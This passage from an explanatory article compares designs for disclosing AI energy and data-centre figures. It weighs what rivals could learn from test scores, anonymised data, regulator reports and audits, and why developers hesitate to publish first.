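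The software is designed for an H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms. At 8 bits per parameter, that memory holds at most 80 billion parameters, with no room left for users' conversations, so the largest models would need several chips. Google would have to test Gemini on chips other than the ones it mostly uses.

Rivals could also learn more about a model's size from a score measured on standard hardware, because they would know the chip and could run the same task on open models of known size. They can't make that comparison with Google's figure for its Gemini apps. They would probably learn less about running costs, because the test doesn't reproduce the reserve machines and changing demand of a real service.

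Exact scores for several tasks could reveal more in combination. Garland and Heneghan's model treats the energy for a request as the sum of two parts:

energy ≈ (input tokens × energy per token read) + (output tokens × energy per token written)

Suppose a task with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens uses 1 watt-hour, and another with 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens uses 4 watt-hours. A rival who knew the token counts could calculate that the model uses about 0.2 joules per token read and 2.9 joules per token written. The rival could then compare the developer's costs with the separate prices the developer charges for input and output. Star ratings would make this calculation far less precise, because each rating covers a range of energy use.

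Customers need separate scores rather than one score for chat, because the energy their requests use varies so much. In Garland and Heneghan's simulations of Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the energy. Multiplying one typical figure by the number of prompts users typed underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4 under present use, and by a factor of about 15 in a 2030 scenario in which agents make many extra calls to the model. These results depend on assumptions about which tasks people give the models. A large customer could also get detailed figures without their being published by writing disclosure into its contract, as Hugging Face recommends.

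### Researchers, regulators and auditors

Some data could stay confidential and still be useful. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have suggested sharing anonymised data to protect trade secrets, according to FlowingData. Operators could pool figures on how hard their servers work without naming their sites, so rivals would learn only what is typical of the industry.

Removing names doesn't hide the largest sites. Anyone who saw an unnamed US site listed as using 3.1 terawatt-hours a year might guess that it was Boydton. The organisers could list such sites only as "above 1 terawatt-hour", or let researchers analyse the data on a secure computer and take away only the results.

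If developers send full reports to a regulator, such as those the AI Office can request, rivals learn nothing unless the data leak. But residents have to trust officials to notice problems and act on them. The regulator could help by publishing its conclusions, such as whether a site used more water than its owner predicted.

An audit could make any of these designs more credible. Suppose a developer stated that its median prompt used less than 0.5 watt-hours. An accounting firm bound by a confidentiality agreement could check the meter readings, the definition of a prompt and the treatment of idle machines, then publish only its opinion. But an audit can't supply missing information, so an audited PUE would still not show how much electricity a site uses. The EU label relies on operators' own reports. Linklaters notes that a review due by the end of 2028 will consider partial auditing.

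### The designs compared

| Design | What a rival learns | What stays hidden | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or regional totals | Overall scale and growth | Single models and most sites | Investors, national forecasters |
| Publication after a year | The scale of past training runs, past demand at a site | Current training and spare capacity | Researchers, and residents near existing sites |
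| Ranges or rounding | Rough size | Exact compute or load factor, if the bands are wide | Residents, the public |
| Ratios such as PUE | Efficiency of cooling and power supply | Total consumption, efficiency of the computers | Buyers comparing similar sites |
| Standard test scores | Rough efficiency, and clues to size if scores are exact | Running costs of the real service | Customers, users |
| Anonymised data sharing | Industry averages | Individual operators, if large sites are masked | Researchers, grid forecasters |
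| Reports to a regulator only | Nothing, unless data leak | Everything the regulator doesn't publish | Officials |
| Third-party audits | Only the published claim and the auditor's opinion | The underlying records | Anyone who relies on the claim |

### The disadvantage of going first

A developer that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return. Hugging Face says the AI Energy Score's ranges don't cover all the models in commercial use, so the first large closed model in the ranking would have few similar models to be compared with. Withholding the figures encourages the exaggerated estimates that Luccioni and colleagues describe, but that harm is spread across all developers, while the first to publish takes the commercial risk alone.

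A rule that applied to every developer would weaken the competitive argument against publishing. Suppose a developer that publishes its figures loses $3 million of business to its only rival. If it publishes alone, it falls $6 million behind. If both have to publish, each loses $3 million and gains $3 million, so neither falls behind, and the public gets both sets of figures.

If every developer had to publish its figures, the losses and gains wouldn't cancel out exactly. A developer with an unusually efficient method would reveal more than it learned, and a less efficient one would benefit. The more efficient developer could still object to the rule to protect its lead, but it could no longer complain that its rivals were staying silent. Publishing grades instead of exact figures, or publishing the figures a year late, would reduce its loss.

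The rule would also have to cover foreign competitors. The EU label doesn't apply to sites outside the EU, and CCIA Europe warns that the scheme could push investment abroad. A disclosure rule that covered every model sold in the EU, as the AI Act does, would bind American and Chinese developers too.

Even a compulsory scheme can put companies that disclose at a disadvantage if their competitors ignore it. Mereu cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of 770 data centres required to report had done so this year, though the Commission's earlier figures imply that about 2,100 have to report. A site that doesn't report gets no label, and an operator expecting a G may prefer having none.
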